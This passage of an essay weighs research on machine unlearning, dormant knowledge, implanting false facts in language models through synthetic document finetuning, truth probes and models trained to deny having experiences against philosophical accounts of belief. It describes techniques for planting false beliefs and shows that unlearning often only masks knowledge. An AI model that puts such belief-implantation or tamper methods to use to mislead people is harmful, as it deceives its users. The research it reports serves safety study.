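The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight increases, and the learning rate, *η*, sets the step size. After very many steps, the network may be able to sort photographs or answer questions. Whatever it has learned from the examples is in its weights.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, point out that one table of weights supports many concepts at once, with no obvious way to match particular weights to particular memories. They looked for a network's equivalent of the engrams that neuroscientists label in mice. In a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds, the engram for cats would be a component of the weights that lets an untrained network recognise cats. Removing it from the trained network would take away that ability without affecting recognition of the other nine kinds. When they subtracted their estimate of such a component,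 accuracy fell for the chosen kind and held steady for the rest.

If this works, it comes close to finding the categorical basis that philosophers wanted for a belief. But accuracy measures only the network's output, and the remaining weights may still hold information about cats that the output no longer shows.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A company may need to do this because someone asks it to delete her personal information, or because a model has learned something dangerous. Researchers call the examples they want to remove the *forget set* and the rest the *retain set*. The usual standard is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the forget set (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*).

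The obvious way to meet this standard is to retrain the model from scratch. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, note that this takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so most methods alter the trained network instead. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, reverses the usual training step, adjusting the network to increase its errors on the forget set.

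By this standard, an unlearned network should get as much right as a network retrained without the deleted data. A network that has never seen a particular photograph of an airplane will usually still recognise the airplane. Similarly, people who had never read about the paint in the warehouse still made two inferences that fitted it.

### Wrong answers from an intact record

The two networks may differ internally even if they give the same answers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network whose first half compresses a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and whose second half reconstructs the features. Researchers can hold the first half fixed and train the second half to reconstruct one feature as almost absent. The shorter list still carries that feature because the half that produces it has not changed. This was bound to happen in the toy network, so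 it shows only that information can be hidden rather than deleted.

In networks that classify pictures, the last layer sorts the patterns of activity that earlier layers produce. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) explain in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that some unlearning methods can move the boundaries the last layer draws while leaving those patterns mostly unchanged.

Whether a language model appears to have forgotten a fact can depend heavily on how you ask about it. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to unlearn facts using only direct questions, then asked about those facts in other ways. For example, to test whether a model had forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, you might ask which physicist who developed relativity won one. One common unlearning method lowers the probability of the old answer. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting,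 this method scored 0.64 with a Llama 3 model on direct questions, but 0.41 on questions that took several steps and 0.21 on questions that reversed the fact.

The model may still store the fact but be unable to retrieve it directly. Or it may have stored the fact separately in each direction and lost one of the two records. This is a practical case of Schwitzgebel's Problem of Causal Specification. A good language model can also infer a missing fact from others it was meant to keep, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn against counting this as a failure of unlearning.

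### A network small enough to read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided some of this guesswork by using two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. In a typical case, the network receives sixteen on-or-off inputs, divided into four groups of four, and has to detect whether all four inputs in any group are on. Each group, or *clause*, stands for a concept. Some neurons detect a clause by learning large positive weights for its inputs, and others reduce false positives.

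The researchers tuned three methods so that the network stopped detecting one clause but still detected the others. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, called a *task vector*, they trained the network further on the clause, noted how its weights changed, and shifted the original weights the opposite way. For the third, *distillation*, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

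They then measured how far the clause's pattern of weights had changed, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. They also trained the networks again and counted how many passes through the data, up to 60, each network needed to detect the clause four times out of five.

| Method | Change in pattern | Passes, training on the lost clause | Passes, training on all clauses | Passes, training on other clauses only |
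|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | none recovered | none recovered |

The pattern remained after gradient ascent, although the networks had stopped reporting the clause. The scale compares the shape of a pattern and ignores its strength, so the weights may have become weaker. But nearly half of these networks, and most of the task-vector ones, regained the clause after training that included no example of it. We would expect this of a masked disposition, so these networks had a dormant concept.

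Kodama and colleagues also asked whether training on other clauses brought back a missing one by changing the weights at random until it happened to reappear, or by undoing the erasure. In the task-vector networks, the weights moved almost entirely along the line on which the erasure had moved them. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back along that line from moving further out, but most of these networks regained the clause, so they had presumably moved back.

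Distillation instead trains a new network, as if Ana taught a replacement everything she knows about subjects other than ghosts. The new network still learned the clause in 17 passes when it was trained on nothing else, so relearning in 7 would be little evidence of dormant knowledge without that comparison. Ebbinghaus also needed a comparison, and used his own first attempt at learning each list.

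Slow relearning can also mislead. The distilled networks failed to learn the clause from data that contained it along with the others, and the researchers suggest that the networks' new way of encoding the other clauses left no easy room for another. If so, the networks' slowness was due to what they had learned since as well as to what they lacked.

### The airplanes that came back

Siddiqui and colleagues made the comparison with a retrained network in a more realistic setting. They tried to make networks unlearn 500 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 50,000 for training. They chose odd-looking airplanes because a network retrained without ordinary ones still recognises those almost perfectly, which would leave nothing to measure.

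The retrained network got slightly under half of the odd airplanes right. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level, so on accuracy alone they seemed to have worked. The researchers then trained each network a little more on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The retrained network's accuracy on the odd airplanes stayed the same, while that of some unlearned networks rose to nearly 100 per cent.

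This is much better evidence of dormancy than anything available for Ana. Seeing other airplanes might have helped a network with the odd ones, but it would have helped the retrained network too. When the researchers replaced the retain set with unfamiliar pictures, recovery was a little weaker. Further training on the old pictures may pull the weights back towards their old values, as it seems to have done in the networks that recognised clauses.

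Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements that helped to predict which networks would recover. One is the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning:

distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …]

Here *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the original weights and *b*₁, *b*₂, … are the new ones. Networks that had moved only a short distance tended to recover. For the other measurement, *linear mode connectivity*, the researchers mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, from all original to all new, and tested the accuracy of each mixture. If accuracy collapses in any of the mixtures, there is a barrier between the two networks. They found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, but none between the original and some of the networks that recovered.

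The distance the weights moved predicted recovery more reliably than the size of the barrier did. One method produced a large barrier without moving the weights very far, and it resisted recovery less well than methods that moved them further. One of those methods added random noise to every weight, then repaired the damage by training on the retain set.

The methods that best prevented recovery also left the networks worst at classifying new pictures, so they seem to have damaged more than the targeted knowledge. Distance measures how much a network has changed, but it doesn't show where the knowledge of airplanes was stored, so a large distance is only indirect evidence that this knowledge is gone. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond small networks and unusual pictures.

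Dehghani and colleagues applied the same comparison to whole classes of pictures. They tried to restore a removed class without real pictures, then subtracted what the same procedure achieved in a network retrained without that class. They could restore classes after several unlearning methods, but the unlearned network did better than the retrained one for only some of these methods. A network that has learned about fur and ears from cats may need very little help to recognise dogs. Such a network is, in Audi's terms, disposed to learn the class, so its recovery is no evidence of a dormant record.

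### Neurons that hold an answer back

If unlearning hides knowledge, something in the network should be doing the hiding. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for it in language models with about three billion weights. They had the models unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from. For each neuron they estimated how much it contributed to the old answer:

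contribution = activity × slope

The slope is now how fast the probability of the answer rises as the neuron becomes more active. A neuron with a positive score raises that probability, and one with a negative score lowers it.

Deleting a fact should weaken the neurons that support the answer. Yang and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried did more to strengthen neurons that suppress the answer, which they call *spurious unlearning neurons*. These neurons are like the packing around Johnston's glass, which keeps it from breaking but leaves it fragile, or the second lesson that Bouton thought a rat learns in extinction, which inhibits the first without erasing it.

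The scores are limited because a slope describes only the effect of a small change in a neuron's activity under present conditions. A neuron that supports an answer might do something else if the neurons opposing it became inactive. So Yang and colleagues also trained the models further to test whether the facts returned. After unlearning by gradient ascent and some retraining on a tenth of the removed facts, the Llama 3.2 model got 68 per cent of the others right. With an unlearning method designed to prevent new opposition from forming, it got 15 per cent right. This supports their explanation, since fewer facts returned when unlearning couldn't rely on suppression.

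Their results after unrelated training are harder to interpret. Llama then got between 13 and 33 per cent of the removed facts right, depending on the method. The researchers treat 33 per cent as the level of random guessing, so these scores are poor evidence that any knowledge returned. The Qwen 2.5 model reached 64 per cent after gradient ascent, which is hard to attribute to guessing. Neither model had a retrained counterpart for comparison.

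### Hidden quickly, lost slowly

Dormancy can also be a stage on the way to deletion. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on an artificial language that has several interchangeable expressions for each symbol, rather like synonyms. They then *fine-tuned* the networks, which means training them further on narrower data, in this case text that used only half of these expressions.

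The networks soon stopped producing the missing expressions. But when one appeared in a text, their internal activity was almost the same as for its surviving synonyms, and they could still use it to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The researchers attribute the two speeds to two processes. Fine-tuning first pushes steadily against the missing expressions, so the number of steps needed to suppress them is proportional to 1/*η*. Once they are suppressed, this push ends and the weights wander at random. A random walk of *T* steps of size *η* typically ends about *η*√*T* from where it started, so the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/*η*². Halving the learning rate should therefore make suppression take twice as long and the loss of understanding four times as long, which fits their measurements.

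Freud's claim that nothing in the mind perishes is therefore false of these networks, though it would have looked true for most of the experiment. The researchers could prevent the decay by continually pulling the weights towards their original values. They found a similar delay in a network that learned two languages and was then trained on only one. They didn't train either network to treat the old material as wrong, so both cases are closer to disuse than to rejection.

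### Names that return without a reminder

The result of a recovery test can depend on which training data it uses. Earlier work suggested that text on the same topic as the removed material restored it best. Yoon and colleagues noticed that this work had used datasets of different sizes, so some models got more training than others. When they trained every model for the same number of steps and recorded its best score, related text lost most of its advantage. After one attempt to remove Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much of it as passages about Harry Potter did.

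They then tested another explanation with a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them. They trained some copies of the model on other questions about the ten, such as where they were born, and other copies on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. Then they asked each copy for the full names of the ten. Training on the names of different authors consistently brought back more of the missing names.

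This is surprising, because the questions about birthplaces contained the missing names and the questions about other authors didn't. It makes sense if unlearning had partly taught the model not to answer questions of that form. A witness who has learned to say nothing whenever a question begins "Where were you" may start talking again after a few harmless questions about his holidays, but only if he still remembers where he was.

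The names are also unusually good evidence that information survived, because a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is unlikely to be a guess, and Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name. In one condition, training on the birthplaces restored nothing, however long it continued, but a little training on other people's names restored the missing ones. Testing with birthplaces alone would have led to the mistaken conclusion that the names were gone.

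If suppression can depend on the form of a question, unlearning should work better when the questions vary. When the researchers rephrased the material in many ways before removing it, less of it came back.

### Invented authors and real landmarks

The invented authors are convenient because researchers know exactly when the model learned about them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that this makes them a poor guide to other knowledge. In models that answer questions about pictures, they compared real faces and landmarks learned in the original training with invented ones added by fine-tuning. During unlearning, performance on the invented ones fell sharply in the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

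One reason is that the researchers can remove fine-tuned knowledge by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. Those weights never contained the invented landmarks, and they still hold everything the model knew at that point. This would truly eradicate the knowledge, as if Ana's therapist had restored a copy of her from before the first ghost story. Going back to a copy without a fact from the original training would also remove nearly everything else the model knows. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any method of removing such a fact must make the model lose some of its other knowledge.

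We can't tell from a quick fall in performance whether the method returned the model to its earlier state or hid the new facts. Yoon and colleagues recovered names that the model had learned in fine-tuning, so even this kind of knowledge can stay dormant. But because it is easier to remove, researchers who test a method only on invented people may overestimate how well it will remove knowledge of real people.

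Researchers may also overestimate how much a model has forgotten if they test it on the same pictures they used for unlearning. A model can stop recognising the photographs of Tokyo Tower that it was trained to forget and still recognise the tower from another angle. Chew and colleagues therefore tested on new pictures, and asked questions in words alone. One method reduced a model's accuracy on one kind of picture question from 75 to 5 per cent, but when the researchers named the subject in words, accuracy fell only from 80 to 74 per cent. The model had kept most of the facts but lost much of its ability to retrieve them from a picture.

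### Knowledge without belief

None of these networks has been shown to believe anything. A network that detects a clause responds reliably to a pattern of inputs, but that isn't enough for belief, since a smoke alarm does the same. Language models are better candidates because they can combine some facts to answer a new question, an ability that Dahal and colleagues' multi-step questions begin to test. But a model can also store a claim without treating it as true. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model reproduced a passage from a Harry Potter novel after researchers had tried to remove it. The passage had evidently survived in some form, but that is no reason to think the model treated the story as true.

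Unlearning also differs from changing someone's mind, because its aim is to leave a network as if it had never encountered the claim. Ana still remembers her grandmother's stories, so she would fail a test of unlearning even if no trace of her belief remained. To find out whether a network can give up a belief as she did, researchers would have to leave it able to describe the claim and change only whether it relies on the claim when answering other questions.

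## When training overwrites a language model's belief, does the old one remain?

A language model can explain the flat-Earth theory as fluently as it explains the evidence against it. It has information about both, so we need to know what else is required for it to believe one of them.

### What would count as a belief?

A language model takes in text and estimates how likely each word is to come next. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it to give answers that people prefer. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but it also made people fairly good at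 finding out what was true. Similarly, a model might predict text about Paris better by keeping track of where Paris is.

That reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none. Whether they do is also hard to check by the usual methods, such as paying people to report their confidence accurately. If someone will pay you 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false, where *x* is the confidence you announce, you can expect to earn most by announcing your real confidence. A language model can't collect the money, and we have no reason to think it would want to.

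But researchers can look inside a model much more easily than inside a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and they count it as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

- *Accuracy.* It should mostly be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* It should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should also work for combinations of claims.
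- *Uniformity.* Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on it in working out what to write.

The last requirement separates believing the Earth is flat from being able to describe the theory. Uniformity is more a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth differently for cities and numbers. Some evidence suggests that models do this even for positive and negative sentences about the same cities.

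### Twenty-four false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They sorted the claims by how plausible the model should find them. Some claims concerned events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its original training text ends, so the model had no old belief about them to overwrite.

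| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, then tried three methods of implanting it. *Prompting* puts the claim in the instructions given to the model before each conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the most effective. *Direct editing* changes selected weights so that, for example, the model's representation of the ideal temperature for baking a cake leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model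 on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers then measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating bakeries' oven maintenance costs. Second, they challenged the claim, for instance by having another model argue against it over four turns of conversation. Third, they looked at the model's internal activity.

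Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest of the story. Prompting and document training led the model to use most claims in related tasks, but worked less well for egregious claims.

Prompting and training on documents gave different results when the researchers challenged the models' answers. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state's constitution. A prompted model answered that the amendment had passed. When the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, it answered that the amendment had been defeated. Given the same instruction, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52 to 48 per cent. Models trained on documents generally kept repeating their claims when challenged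 this way, except for some of the egregious claims.

Prompting had not changed the model's weights, so whatever it had learned about Kansas was still there, masked by the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training models on documents that each came with the relevant claim in a marked block of instructions. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the claim when someone kept arguing with them.

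### Was the model only pretending?

A model trained on 40,000 documents about an imaginary Kansas might have learned only to pretend that they are true. To check this, Slocum and colleagues took a copy that had not been trained on such documents and instructed it to pretend that a claim was true. It pretended well when asked plain questions, but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations devised so that a false answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained model did, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff.

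The researchers also tried to make the model learn the claims as pretence. When they put a warning on every document that its contents were false, the model still came to accept the more plausible claims. This is a little like Gilbert's Spinozan reader, who accepts a sentence before rejecting it, except that here the rejection came first and did not prevent acceptance. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations with explicit instructions to pretend, and then removed the instructions, it no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary answers unchanged.

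So the document-trained models were probably doing more than acting, but that does not tell us what had happened to the old belief. The trained models became much more likely to give the true answer when they were shown a search result describing the true events. This need not mean that the old belief had returned, because an invented search result supporting the false claim had an effect of similar size on the original model, and a model that had never heard of the Kansas vote would presumably also believe a web page about it.

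Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more and more time to reason about six of the claims made little difference. It changed its judgment of whether a claim was true in at most about a tenth of cases. In one answer it mentioned that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes, then settled on 450°F. It had kept the information but no longer accepted it. When the model did change its judgment, it usually went from rejecting to accepting egregious claims, but from accepting to rejecting more plausible ones.

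### The model with two laws of gravity

According to Newton, the force between two masses depends on the square of the distance between them:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

One of the implanted claims replaces *r*² with *r*³ in the law of gravity, so doubling the distance reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. After document training, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and its beliefs about gravity also affected its estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the cube law, it could identify the law as false.

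One explanation is that the model's old belief in the square law was dormant while it solved the problems, and that the request for criticism brought it out. The request contained no physics, so the model must have drawn on something from its earlier training. The researchers hinted that the text contained a mistake, but the Kansas model got the same sort of hint and didn't find the mistake.

But the model may not have kept a belief in the square law. Under a cube law, a planet nudged out of a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or away from it. A model that knew the planets don't do this could work out that the cube law was wrong, so it may have had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe that the law was wrong. One useful test would be to ask the model to criticise a *correct* passage about gravity. If it "corrected" the square law to the cube law, its earlier criticism of the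 cube law would look like just a response to being asked to find fault. If it left the square law alone, the case for a dormant belief would be stronger.

Another explanation is that the model has two fragments, one for solving problems and one for finding mistakes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect a contradiction to cause trouble once both fragments were active. In one test, Slocum and colleagues put the true and false accounts side by side and asked the trained models which was more likely. The models did not reliably favour the false account when the claim was egregious, so the old view seems to do better when it competes directly with the new one. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so each conversation starts from the same state. The model can identify the contradiction in one conversation and use the cube law again in the next. The same behaviour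 in a person would be good evidence for fragments, because people can learn from noticing a contradiction, but the model would behave this way with or without fragments.

The third possibility is that the model has no settled belief about gravity. This seems the best description of its attitude. Schwitzgebel would say that the model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the cube law and lacks others. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model does poorly on coherence, so it is less helpful to talk of belief at all. The model still has enough information to reject the cube law, so its training did not erase everything that had supported the old belief. We can't tell from a couple of kinds of question whether that information amounts to a belief in the square law. The published transcripts are also about Kansas, not gravity, so we don't know how the model explained its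 criticism.

Implanting the claim may not have caused the inconsistency. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a model's belief varies with the context depends mostly on what the belief is about, not on how the model acquired it. An implausible claim conflicts with many other things the model has learned, so something can count against it in more contexts.

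In one sense the old belief certainly remained. Slocum and colleagues used a common training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, so removing the new weights would restore the old model, including its belief in the inverse square law. In this respect the new weights resemble the packing in Johnston's glass. But they take part in all the model's calculations, including those about gravity, so the combined network is a different network, more like the toughened glass than the packed one.

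### What a truth probe can show

Since the model's answers depend so much on the question, it is natural to look at its internal activity instead. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to do this. It works like a single neuron, taking a weighted sum of some of the model's activity:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the model's activations at the end of a statement, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 true and false statements on topics such as whether a named airline is a company. They applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted claim, and counted a pair as a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true *and* the true one as false.

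After document training, the probe classified most new claims as true and the old beliefs they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims. Prompting had much the same effect on the probe, although it only masks what the model knows. A probe can therefore classify an old belief as false while the model retains everything it needs to reassert it. The probe shows how the model is treating a statement now, but it can give the same reading whether the old belief is masked or eradicated.

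A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting something else. Herrmann and Levinstein tested some earlier probes that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe can also pick up a property that correlates with truth in its training sentences, such as being what most Westerners believe.

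In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they hadn't tampered with. They then trained *adversarial* probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted falsehoods. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the answer.

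These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The misses on later events are not surprising, because the model had no old beliefs about those events for the probes to find. Those claims are the closest thing in the experiment to a never-believer baseline. The three misses on earlier events are more interesting, because the model's original training text contradicted those claims, yet the probes found no sign of it.

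The old beliefs may still have survived, because the probes tested only one layer and could detect only differences that appear in a weighted sum of its activations. The model might also have known little about those events to begin with, leaving little to overwrite.

The model also didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes did detect. When the researchers examined one of the probes, it seemed to rely partly on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and partly on how normal the statement seemed. The invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference. Such a response wouldn't show disbelief, since a person can believe something and remember being surprised by it.

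Researchers have to change a trace of an old belief and see what the model does to find out whether the trace matters. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was using that representation as a belief. In the gravity model, researchers could look for a trace of the square law and push it towards truth while the model solves a problem. They would need to check, as with the light in the mouse experiments, that the push was reviving something old rather than creating something new.

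### Trained to deny having experiences

Chatbots fine-tuned to behave as assistants often say they are only programs when asked whether they are conscious. It is easy to confuse what a model *reports* about itself, what it *believes* about itself, and what, if anything, it *experiences*.

Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that models from three families produced first-person descriptions of experience when prompted to focus on their own processing. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted internal features associated with deception and role play. The model claimed to have experiences almost every time they suppressed these features, and went back to describing itself as a program without consciousness when they amplified them.

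This result suggests that the model is playing a role when it denies being conscious, and that training taught it to withhold a self-description it would otherwise give. If the claim to be conscious were an act, suppressing role play should have made the claim rarer, as most people would have predicted. The pretending experiment with false facts makes this interpretation more plausible, because a model in that experiment also learned to give certain answers only when playing a role.

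*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) defends another explanation, which Berg and colleagues had mentioned as a possibility. Models train on text full of people describing their own experiences. A model may reproduce this way of talking without representing it as a performance, in which case suppressing the features for deception and role play would not stop it. On this account, the training did cover something up, but it may have been only a habit of writing the way people do.

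Other work also suggests that fine-tuning suppresses some reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activity and tested whether the model could report it. The model did so more often after they removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests. The researchers could check these reports because they knew what they had inserted, but nobody can check a report of being conscious this way. The paper warns that removing the direction could also produce reports that are more convincing but unfaithful, and that its results are not evidence of experience.

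A restored report may also not be stable enough to express a belief. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that models' reports of emotion-like states can be manipulated through the meaning of the surrounding words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompts designed to provoke anxiety raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and that relaxing prompts partly lower them again. It adds that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. Before being trained to deny having experiences, a model could presumably have continued a nurse's diary or a dog's thoughts, so it isn't obvious that it ever had a settled view of itself to remove.

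The model is withholding its old self-description, because it can still produce it once researchers change its activity. This tells us very little about whether the model has experiences. A soldier who has learned never to complain may still have toothache, but a model that has never felt anything would be telling the truth when it denied having feelings, whatever its reasons for denying them.

The first two measures of belief depth could help to test whether the model believes it has experiences. Researchers could suppress the same features and, without mentioning consciousness, ask the model to list everyone who might suffer if the cooling failed in the data centre where it runs. A model that claims to have experiences but lists only the technicians is not using the claim as a premise. If it included itself, and kept doing so after someone argued with it for several turns, that would be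 some reason to think the training had left a belief in place and only kept the model from expressing it.

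## Can any test show that a belief is gone?

Suppose Ana has given up her belief in ghosts, but wakes one night in an old house convinced that there is one on the stairs. This might seem to show that she had believed in ghosts all along. If she had slept soundly instead, she might still have had the belief, with no creaking stair to trigger it. If this reasoning is right, a therapist could discover that a patient's belief had survived, but could never confirm that it was gone.

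Augustine of Hippo, writing around the year 400, thought that if a reminder brings something back to us, we had not completely forgotten it. We agree that it is right rather than taking it as something new. He reasoned that "were it utterly blotted out of the mind, we should not remember it", even with the reminder (quoted in *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*).

Researchers have argued for decades about whether amnesia destroys memories or only makes them inaccessible. In *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, Nader (2006) asked those who favoured inaccessibility whether any evidence could refute them, and those who favoured destruction whether anyone could prove that a memory was absent. He also complained that researchers were treating the recovery of a performance as the recovery of a memory. This substitution is the weak point in Augustine's view,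 because a person can do or believe the same thing again for a new reason.

### Cleopatra's children

There is a formal theory of how a rational person gives up beliefs and takes them back. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, *K*, which includes everything that follows logically from them. *K* ÷ *p* is what she still believes after withdrawing the sentence *p*, and *K* + *p* is what she believes after adding *p* and drawing all the consequences. Withdrawing a belief should cost her as few other beliefs as possible, which is the idea behind the theory's *recovery postulate*:

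*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

In words, if she withdraws *p* and then adds it back, she regains every belief she started with. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, give an example in which this seems right. You believe you have your latchkey, fail to find it in the usual pocket, and stop believing you have it. Half a second later you find the key and regain all your original beliefs.

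Sven Ove Hansson also devised the best-known counterexample to the recovery postulate. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a historical novel, so you no longer believe that she had any children. Then you learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. You should now believe that she had a child but keep an open mind about whether it was a boy or a girl. The recovery postulate implies that you again believe she had both a son and a daughter.

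The trouble comes from a sentence you probably never noticed believing. While you thought that Cleopatra had a son, you were also committed to this:

*if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son*

Logicians count such a conditional as true whenever its first part is false. This one would be true if Cleopatra had no children, so it can't help to prove that she had any. A theory that removes as little as possible therefore keeps it when you stop believing that she had children. If you then learn that she had a child, you must again believe that she had a son and, by the same reasoning, a daughter. The result is worse in Hansson's other example, where someone stops believing that George is a criminal and so also stops believing that he is a mass murderer. When she later learns that George is a shoplifter, the postulate requires her to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

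Makinson replied that these examples depend on your believing one thing only because of another, and that a bare set of sentences doesn't record such reasons. He thought the recovery postulate was acceptable when those reasons were left out. Hansson answered that people always have such reasons for their beliefs, so it is hard to find an example without them to test the postulate on. Hansson seems right about people. Ana believed in the ghost on the landing only because her grandmother said it was there. If she found excellent evidence of a ghost in a Scottish castle, she should believe in that ghost without believing again in the one on the landing.

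But even if we accept the postulate, it does not support the idea that a belief's return proves you held it all along. After you learned about the novel, you no longer believed that the son existed. You came to believe it again because you had kept a conditional and then learned that its first part was true. In Audi's terms, you were disposed to believe that the son existed, and the new information led you to believe it.

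We can't use AGM to determine whether Ana's old belief is dormant, because AGM is a theory of rational change and doesn't represent unconscious states. A sentence is either in the belief set or outside it. The philosopher Isaac Levi even suggested reading the set as what a person is *committed* to believing, which may be far more than she believes. The example shows only that a belief can return without having persisted in the meantime.

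### Learned in one step

Something similar can happen in a neural network. Anyone can further train a model whose weights are public, so it matters whether a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge will be slow to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a proof that it need not be slow in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026).

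Their example has a single weight, *a*, and has to learn to repeat its input, *x*, which is always 1 or −1:

output = *ax*

error = ½(*a* − 1)²

The weight starts at 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The slope of the error is *a* − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a learning rate of 1, a single training step gives:

new *a* = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The network now repeats every input perfectly. To represent a model whose developers had excluded the relevant data, Rosati and colleagues added a second weight and trained only that one, on unrelated material. The first weight stayed at 0 until someone supplied the excluded examples, and then the network learned them in one training step. It had never had this knowledge before, but an observer who saw only that step might well say the knowledge had been dormant.

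This is a toy, built so that the answer is one step away, and it doesn't show that a real language model would learn anything so quickly. But Rosati and colleagues also experimented with BERT-Tiny, a small language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text. They taught it to sort news stories into four categories, then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news. Finally, they counted how many training steps different versions needed to learn that distinction:

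| Version of the network | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Taught to sort the news, then scrubbed | 252 |
| General training only | 75 |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |

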